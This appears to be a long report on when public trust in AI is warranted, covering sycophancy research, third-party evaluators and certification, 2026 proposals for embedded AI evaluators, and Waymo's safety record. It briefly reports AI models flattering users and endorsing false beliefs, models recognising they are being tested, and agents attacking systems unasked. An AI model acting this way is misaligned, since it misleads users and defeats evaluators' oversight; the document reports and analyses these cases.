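In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that limited flattery. People who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

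In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects trust. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses higher and trusted the model more. The added trust was unwarranted, because a model that always takes the user's side does so even when the user is wrong.

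Flattery can also reduce trust. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, people answered factual questions with either the standard ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them. They could check the answers, and they trusted the agreeable version less. People can't check advice about a quarrel in the same way, which may be why flattery worked in that experiment but not in this one. In a 2025 experiment with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that agreeing with users raised trust in a chatbot that was not especially friendly but lowered it in a very friendly one, which seemed less genuine.

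Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to be warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. A user who takes warmth as a sign that a chatbot is looking after her interests may therefore put more trust in a less accurate model.

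### What designers can change

When a chatbot says how sure it is, this clearly affects people's trust, but the evidence that it improves their decisions is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using an AI search tool. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers themselves. Steyvers and colleagues found no such gain, and Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for this. A warning probably helps most when people know something about the subject or can check the answer elsewhere. It also has to be accurate, because saying "I'm not sure" before every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

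Designers can also show a system's limits in the cases where they apply. A hospital could tell doctors during training that its scan reader often misses tumours behind the heart, or it could display the miss rate whenever a scan shows something there. In the skin cancer experiment, a general warning had only a weak and inconsistent effect, which is some reason to prefer the second approach. But every participant saw the same kinds of scores, so the experiment did not compare having warnings on individual cases with having none. Ordinary explanations are a poor substitute for such warnings, since Raees and Papangelis found that showing similar examples, or the features behind a prediction, generally did not help people rely on AI appropriately.

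Reported results are better for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Getting a second opinion also helped. Most of these studies used people with no special expertise, and about a third used simulated AI, so the methods may work differently for doctors or lawyers. When Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several forcing designs in 2021, people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses designs by user approval would tend to reject the most effective ones.

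Feedback on outcomes has the clearest support. People in the dating experiment adjusted to the accuracy they saw, and people who saw rain and loan results could identify a useless model. Where results don't appear by themselves, someone has to check the AI's output. A law firm, for example, could check a random tenth of the citations its chatbot supplies. If the firm uses 200 citations a year and 10% are false, it would find about two false ones in a sample of 20. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, whereas lawyers who don't sample notice mostly obvious errors.

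Smaller differences in error rates take far more checking than one user can do. A person would need to check about 430 answers from each of two chatbots to reliably tell which is wrong 5% of the time and which 10%. If 1,000 users each checked one randomly chosen answer and shared the result, they would have more than enough.

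## How others can vouch for a system the public cannot check

Most people will never check even ten of an AI system's answers, so their trust can reflect its reliability only if someone else tests the system and they have good reason to believe the result. Third-party assessment is meant to meet this need through testing, auditing or certification by a body other than the developer. But the public then needs a way to tell good assessors from bad ones.

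### Choosing whom to believe

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree about something she can't judge for herself. She can look at the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each. Goldman thinks all of these can help, but some are easy to misuse.

When two experts disagree, a layperson often can't tell whether their technical claims are true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman accepts as a sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. If a critic says that a company's tests left out some kind of failure, readers can at least see whether the company replies to that point. A polished reply is weaker evidence now than when Goldman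 wrote in 2001, since a chatbot can write one for anybody.

Several experts who agree may provide no more evidence than one. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that the same can be true of people who sometimes think for themselves. A second expert's agreement adds nothing if she is as likely to agree with the first when he is wrong as when he is right. So ten news stories that repeat a developer's test score count as one source, and two laboratories that use the same flawed test questions may make the same mistake.

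People can choose a doctor by her licence because other doctors have examined her. AI evaluators have no equivalent licence that the public would recognise. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access.

Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Many of the people who know most about the leading AI models work for the companies that make them, or need those companies' permission to study them. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what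 a layperson should do when all the experts may have such interests, and suspects that this is usually the case.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. An AI evaluator could build a record in the same way, for example by predicting that a system that reads scans will miss 4% to 6% of tumours at a particular hospital, which could publish the count a year later. Each new model starts without a history, but an evaluator who was right about ten earlier models is still worth listening to about the eleventh. Track records don't work for rare disasters, because someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 will almost certainly seem right even if the true risk is one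 in 100.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues for giving up the problem. Even if that is too pessimistic, few patients will research the interests and past forecasts of whoever tested the system that reads their hospital's scans, and a certificate is supposed to spare them that work.

### When a certificate carries information

As with procedural measures, a certificate is evidence of reliability only if it is harder for unreliable systems to get than for reliable ones. Suppose half of all scan readers are reliable, and two bodies issue certificates.

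| | Strict seal | Lax seal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable systems that get it | 90% | 95% |
| Unreliable systems that get it | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that a system with the seal is reliable | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that a system without the seal is reliable | 12.5% | 33% |

For every 100 reliable and 100 unreliable systems, the strict body approves 90 of the reliable ones and 30 of the unreliable ones, so 75% of the systems with its seal are reliable. The lax body approves 95 and 90, so its seal raises the chance that a system is reliable from 50% to only 51%. People who respond correctly to the presence or absence of the strict seal will have an average confidence of 69% in reliable systems and 31% in unreliable ones. With the lax seal, they will average about 50% for both.

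If the public treats the two seals alike and is 75% confident in any system with either seal, its confidence in systems with the lax seal is 24 percentage points higher than is warranted.

The lax seal becomes a worse sign of reliability if developers can choose which seal to apply for. Suppose the makers of 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable systems all try for the strict seal, and those who fail then apply for the lax one and pass at the usual rates. The lax seal goes to 95 reliable systems and 630 unreliable ones, so only 13% of the systems that carry it are reliable, and a buyer would do better to treat it as a warning.

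Something like this seems to have happened with website privacy seals. In a 2011 study, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe, the best-known seal at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

A second seal helps only if its assessor works independently. If another body as strict as the first separately tests and approves a system, the chance that the system is reliable rises from 75% to 90%. If the second body simply accepts the first one's report, the chance stays at 75%, as Goldman's argument about followers implies.

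### How people respond to labels

In a 2023 study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI. Labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about data and privacy more than worries about the system's performance, which weakens the case that labels will make trust follow reliability.

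In 2024, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Judging a seal by its issuer is sensible if people know which institutions are strict. But if they trust an institution because its name is familiar, they may give more weight to a lax seal from a famous institution than to a strict one from an institution they have never heard of.

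Neither study was designed to test whether people trust a strict seal more than a lax one, which is what matters most for warranted trust. Researchers could test this by telling participants how many systems each body had tested and how many it had rejected. If participants still trusted both seals equally, publishing the figures would not be enough.

### Evidence that ordinary people can judge

Bran Knowles and John Richards argued in 2021 that the public's trust in AI depends mainly on the authorities that regulate AI. Most people encounter AI in banks, hospitals and shops without assessing the particular systems. They trust it if they believe someone has set rules and will punish those who break them. Knowles and Richards concluded that developers should write technical documents for auditors who can use them, and that the public mainly needs to know that capable auditors exist.

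People already rely on others to vouch for medicines, since hardly anyone reads the trial data before taking an antibiotic. In the OECD's survey, confidence in the regulation of new technologies was the best predictor of optimism about government AI, which also fits the argument. But trust that comes through a regulator is warranted only if the regulator would notice when a system became less reliable. Americans' low confidence in AI regulators is also a problem for the argument.

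O'Neill is more sceptical of official checks. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argued that Britain's growing system of targets and audits was damaging the professions it was meant to make accountable. Officials measured what was easy to count, so schools had a reason to steer pupils towards subjects with easy good grades, and hospitals had to concentrate on waiting lists even where other things mattered more to patients. She proposed "intelligent accountability" instead, in which independent people with enough time and knowledge judge the work itself and report on it. In her later work she stresses that the public needs evidence it can assess, not just access to information.

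A hospital could easily announce that its AI scan reader meets 112 requirements of a standard, but patients would learn almost nothing from that. Most patients could understand a report that a university laboratory tested the system on 500 of the hospital's own scans with tumours, and that the system missed 20 while the hospital's radiologists missed 35 of the same 500.

O'Neill disagrees less with Knowles and Richards than it first appears, because the public can leave the technical documents to auditors and still ask simple questions about the auditors. People can ask whether the auditors depend on the developer, whether they can fail a system, and whether they publish their verdicts so that others can see if they proved right.

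### Trust by association

A developer with a poor reputation might hope to gain trust by working with a partner that people like. *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya* (Chen, Kombo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on government. The researchers told 11,290 people in and around Nairobi about a new website for county services such as parking and business permits. They told one randomly chosen group that the county government was launching it, another that the telephone company Safaricom was, and a third that the two were launching it together. Beforehand, people trusted Safaricom more than their county government, with average scores of 3.52 and 3.15 out of 4.

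Hearing about the partnership did not clearly raise trust in the county government compared with hearing about the government alone, even among people who trusted Safaricom but not the government, whose trust had the most room to rise. People who heard only about Safaricom were more willing to use the website but trusted the government less. The drop came mainly from people who already distrusted the government, perhaps because they concluded that a company was doing the government's job.

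Chen and colleagues suggest that people already had firm opinions of their government, and that Safaricom had nothing to lose if the government let those people down. They contrast this with Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, where community representatives who visited their neighbours did seem to raise trust in the national government. Those representatives would have suffered socially if they had misled their neighbours.

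The Kenyan sample was mostly young and male, and about four-fifths of participants trusted both the government and Safaricom at the start, so trust had little room to rise. The Kenyan government is one of Safaricom's two largest shareholders, so the company was hardly an outsider. More importantly, Safaricom was helping to provide the service, and nobody said that it had checked the government's work. The experiment therefore tested whether trust spreads by association. It didn't, which is good news for anyone who wants trust to follow reliability, because a popular partner is no evidence that a system works. An AI company that wants to gain trust through an outside body should ask that body to judge its system, and the body should have something to lose if it judges wrongly.

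### How vouching fails

Assessors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they assess pay them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate those securities and could switch to another agency. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating by the agency Moody's in 2006 were later downgraded.

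Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of those ratings, so the crisis alone doesn't prove that payment distorted them. The 1970s provide better evidence, because Moody's began charging bond issuers a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years, and that the difference disappeared once both charged issuers.

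A certificate can become less informative if its issuer becomes more lenient. If the strict body in the earlier example starts to approve 60% of unreliable systems to keep customers, the chance that a system it certifies is reliable falls from 75% to 60%. People who have not heard of the change will trust the certificate as much as before.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

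A regulator can also fail by leaving its work to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing's early safety assessment described software that could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the outcome catastrophic. A congressional investigation later found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the regulator knew of this test result and did not report it. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

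Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the American certificate, so their approvals added little evidence that the plane was safe. Passengers saw that many authorities had approved the plane but could not know that most of them had followed the American regulator.

Even an honest and independent test can mislead if it differs from real use. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, describe the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003, killing three people. Before the war, testers had used hundreds of simulated aircraft flights and tens of passes by real aircraft. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that the tests had not included. The Patriot also intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war, but this record did not show whether it could recognise a friendly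 plane.

A product can perform differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Some AI models produce text during evaluations stating that they are probably being tested, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic has promoted several forms of outside assessment for its own industry. In June it proposed that each leading developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for evaluators inside AI companies who would have access like an employee's, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. *We Must Pace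 the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, includes embedded evaluators and outside testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

The case for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm while a company is using it internally, long before release, and that safety also depends on how the company monitors its models. Its example is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Apollo tests AI models and is moving towards embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but readers can judge these arguments for themselves.

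Anthropic has already tried the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR first studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks.

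METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but not all of the evidence behind them. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning and have to rely on its judgement.

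There is some evidence that METR's judgement is independent. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In Goldman's terms, an evaluator that sometimes disagrees in public is less likely to be a mere follower, so its agreement on other points is stronger evidence.

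In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant in the same position would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them. METR's lack of independent authority is the strongest of the objections, since an evaluator who can lose her access has a reason to be careful about what she publishes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks more generally whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow down.

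A government assessor would not need the company's permission. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A mandatory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which a US government centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staffing. The institute also suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five leading developers.

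| Proposal | Independence from the developer | Power to fail a system | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator engaged by the developer | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | None | A review |
| Evaluators inside the company, as at Anthropic | No payment, but the company controls access | None | Conclusions, with much of the evidence removed |
| Government test with a deadline | Strong | None | Depends on the rules |
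| Government test with power to block | Strong | Yes | Depends on the rules |

The last option is the best in this table, but many Americans might distrust even a strict government test when the other party is in power. Government testers may also learn less about a model than evaluators who work beside its developers. A law could combine the two approaches by giving embedded evaluators a right of access, paying them from a common fund, and requiring them to report to a regulator that can stop a release. The regulator could also assign them to companies at random, as in Gujarat, although there may be too few qualified evaluators for that now.

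Assessors should publish every verdict, including rejections, with a forecast of how often each approved system will fail. If an assessor approves all 40 systems it examines, the public can't tell whether the systems were good or the assessor was lax. If it rejects 12, and the other 28 fail about as often as it forecast, someone who knows nothing about AI has good reason to believe its assessment of the next one.

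## Self-driving taxis: the steps applied to one case

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver in 14 American cities. It publishes how far its cars drive and how often they crash, and outside researchers have tested its safety claims. Pollsters have asked Americans about self-driving cars since 2016. Few other AI systems have such a long record to compare with public trust.

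### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
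| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark starts from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

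The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, even though both drivers crashed. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles driven makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo's staff published this method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their first comparison, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety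 features.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including the doubtful cases. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

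In San Francisco, though, they found only 35% fewer crashes. They also put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the area is 6.71. The two teams defined the area differently, and Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts. Even so, the fivefold gap is a reason to be cautious about Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in the city. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower benchmark.

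All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself. If they were low only because Waymo exaggerated its mileage, every type of crash would be below the human benchmark by the same proportion. But injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares crash types without using mileage, and its results are consistent with this pattern.

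### Objections to the comparison

Some critics accept the figures but think human drivers are too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says "safer than humans" is better than nothing but still "unlivable". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating human drivers does not make a car safe, since the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with sober professional drivers, but Waymo says no public data exist for one.

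Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because its cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, told the San Francisco Chronicle (republished by Mass Transit) that robotaxis increase traffic, which creates the conditions for more crashes. Whether they add crashes overall depends on what people would otherwise have done. Waymo's cars prevent crashes when they replace driving but add risk when they replace train journeys. Based on Waymo's own crash rates, its cars reduce injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of their total miles, including those without passengers,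 replace miles that people would have driven.

### Deaths and serious injuries

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no deaths on its record, a fleet's true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the distance driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one, it would therefore have to drive this far without a death:

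Miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles and had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. A fair comparison with human drivers includes these deaths, even though other drivers seem to have caused them, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

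If those were the only two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show that its death rate is below the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. But the national rate includes freeways and country roads. On ordinary streets in Waymo's cities, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo thinks it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

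Serious injuries are about ten times as common as deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. Waymo had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while the benchmark predicts about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky, its true rate is very probably at least 85% below the benchmark. This is good evidence that the cars also prevent deaths, though it would not reveal a rare fault that usually kills. It is also only weak evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo has only recently begun to drive.

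### What a crash rate leaves out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

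Hardly any of this shows up in the crash figures. The cars sent requests for human help when their software had low confidence about what to do, which works well when a few cars need help at once but not when a large part of the fleet does. A thousand human drivers would not all have stopped for the same reason. San Franciscans therefore had good reason to trust the cars less in an emergency, even if they trusted them just as much as before on ordinary days.

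Waymo apologised and said it had changed its software and its training for hotline staff. At a public hearing in March, it would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car. Outsiders need those two numbers to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

In spring 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* also reports a federal investigation into Waymos that illegally passed stopped school buses. Someone who cares most about the safety of children getting off a bus might reasonably give those violations more weight than the overall crash rate.

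### A decade of national surveys

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

Fear of self-driving cars was falling before 2018. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier. Then, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver at the wheel was not watching the road. Five days later, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, died in California. *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust,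 poll says* (Hawkins) reports that fear rose from 63% to 73% in AAA's next survey.

The rise fits the idea that a few conspicuous failures can undo trust quickly. How much of it was reasonable depends on which cars people had in mind. Federal investigators found that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings, which is a very good reason to distrust Uber's cars but a weak one to distrust a competitor's. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so its figures can't show whether people made that distinction.

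The jump from 55% to 68% is harder to explain. AAA published the 2023 figure in March, seven months before the Cruise scandal, so the scandal can't be the cause. AAA's research director told Automotive Fleet that the organisation had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust. One plausible cause is news about crashes in cars with driver-assistance systems, which many people may not distinguish from driverless taxis.

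In AAA's 2025 survey, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). AAA's research foundation runs a separate yearly survey, and its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis from 2019 to 2025, although more comfortable with automated trains. The robotaxi question was about cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions, which nobody has built yet. Waymo's cars operate only in certain places and conditions, so people could think well of Waymo and still be wary of the cars in the question.

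Trust is also low in the latest national figures. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% of adults would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. So national trust hardly rose over the years in which Waymo built up its record.

Part of the reason is that people care about more than crashes. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi. When told to assume that robotaxis were "100 percent safe", 42% still said they would never use one. Hawkins reports in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis* that 56% would choose a human-driven taxi over a perfectly safe robotaxi, while 12% would choose the robotaxi. Some people surely didn't believe the premise. Others may care about drivers' jobs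 or like having somebody to talk to, and a better crash record won't change their minds.

### San Francisco

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for allowing driverless taxis in San Francisco rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomes the cars, which is a reason to look for a second source. The survey question was also about what the city should allow, which is different from trust, because a voter could support robotaxis without wanting to ride in one.

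The San Francisco Chronicle's 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF's poll found 67% positive, but it offered no middle answer. Among people who took a side, 70% were positive in both polls. The match is partly luck, since the questions differ, but it suggests that the enthusiasm GrowSF found was real. The Chronicle published its poll after the blackout and the flood recall, so neither seems to have turned the city against the cars. Whether they had a smaller effect is unknown, because nobody asked the same question just before and just after the blackout.

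### Why San Francisco differs

Exposure is the usual explanation. Bishop found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* cites a January 2026 poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, in which 52% of people in areas where Waymo operates thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% of people elsewhere. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that in Texas, 36% of people in Austin considered driverless cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston.

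But people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them, and Waymo may have started in cities that were likely to welcome it. Los Angeles doesn't fit the exposure theory well. Waymo had driven 67 million miles there by June, with 65% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. Yet *Rise of the Machines*, a USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 county residents, found that only 9% rated driverless cars safe from accidents, compared with 27% for private cars. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year, so seeing the cars in traffic may build much less trust than riding in them.

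Even people who ride in Waymos can't learn the company's crash rate from their own trips. Suppose a San Franciscan takes 100 trips of five miles each. Her chance of being in a crash that injures somebody is about 0.03% at Waymo's overall rate and about 0.19% at the human rate. Either way, she will almost certainly not be in one. She learns whether the car brakes smoothly and arrives on time, and may take these as signs that it is safe.

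A city's residents can together learn more about the cars' safety than one passenger can. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 55 injury crashes in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with the roughly 550 that human drivers would have had. Residents would probably have heard about it if the cars had crashed ten times as often, since local news covers even minor robotaxi incidents. So the safety record could influence trust even among people who have never looked it up.

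When GrowSF asked supporters to explain their views in their own words, 30% said that the cars are safer than human drivers and 16% that they are safer than ride-shares, while 18% called the service dependable or efficient and 9% mentioned convenience. "Safer than ride-shares" may refer less to crashes than to personal safety. In Los Angeles, 21% of women rated driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for taxis with drivers, such as Uber's. Protection from harassment or crime is a good reason to trust a driverless car, but it doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

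Cruise's departure is an underrated explanation for the rise in support. By the end of 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had been in 32 crashes in San Francisco that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report to the police, and Waymo's had been in about six. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for them to calculate its crash rate. Still, voters asked about "driverless vehicles" in September 2023 were judging both fleets, and by July 2025 voters were judging mostly Waymo's. If the worse operator's exit raised support, people were responding to a real improvement in the cars on their streets, even though no individual car had improved.

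Ideology explains differences between San Franciscans better than it explains the change over time. In the Chronicle's poll, 54% of moderates and 25% of progressives thought the cars were a good thing. Both groups see the same cars, so the crash record can't account for that gap. Views about jobs and large technology companies probably account for much of it. But support rose by 23 points in under two years, and the city's ideology would have had to change enormously to cause that.

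People can also become more willing to use robotaxis without thinking better of the company. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 more Americans were considering Waymo, while Americans' impression of it got worse. Waymo's arrival in more cities may explain both changes, since it gave people there a new way to travel and new reasons to complain.

### Can people tell Waymo from Tesla?

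Comparing Waymo with Tesla tests resolution. Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, at first with safety drivers. By September 2026, Tesla had more than 200 cars operating without safety drivers in Austin and five other cities, while Waymo had more than 4,000, according to Fortune (2026).

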